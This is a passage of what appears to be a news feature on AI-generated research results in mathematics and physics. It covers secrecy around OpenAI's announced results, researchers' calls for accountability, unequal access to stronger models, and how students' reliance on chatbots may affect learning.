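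Secrecy makes the work slower still. Mathematicians at the Royal Society meeting in October complained that withholding details makes needless errors more likely and can create an illusion of progress, Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI did release the reasoning behind its ten August results, but Collas notes that the manuscript named no author and none of the people who had helped prepare it, so readers could follow the model's reasoning but could not ask anyone why it took that path. He wants companies to answer four questions about any result they announce: whether the full argument is public, who chose the problem and when, who has checked it independently, and whom readers can contact.

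Access to the models matters because questioning a model is becoming one of the main ways to understand its results. Yuen tried his open problem on GPT-5.5 a month before OpenAI's announcement, and the model made little progress. OpenAI's researchers had a stronger model that he could not use, so they had both the answer and a better way to ask about it. Peter Woit has heard that many physicists at October's KITP workshop on AI would not discuss their ideas in front of people connected to the AI companies, for fear that the companies would use better models to exploit those ideas first. He has also heard that a small group of American theorists is seeking preferred access to models from three companies. Neither account has been confirmed, but both are consistent with physicists expecting access to determine who makes discoveries.

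OpenAI has offered free model access to 100,000 scientists. Collas welcomes the contact but notes that the company can withdraw access at any time. Anyone who has a proof can check it without permission. But with a theory like the trillion-number program, the company that owned the computers could decide who could query it. Everyone else would know less about gravity than the company's customers, even if they knew the theory was true.

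People also have to be able to understand what machines discover, and they mostly learn to do that by doing research. Wrishik Naskar, a particle theorist at the DESY laboratory in Germany, tells Malone that he takes problems to his supervisor, while many others now ask ChatGPT first. Economists have found that organisations absorb outside knowledge well only if they do their own research, and Collas fears the same is true of whole fields. He also sees a benefit for students, who can now find out in an afternoon instead of months that they have asked the wrong question. How much they learn probably depends largely on whether they try a problem themselves before asking the model.
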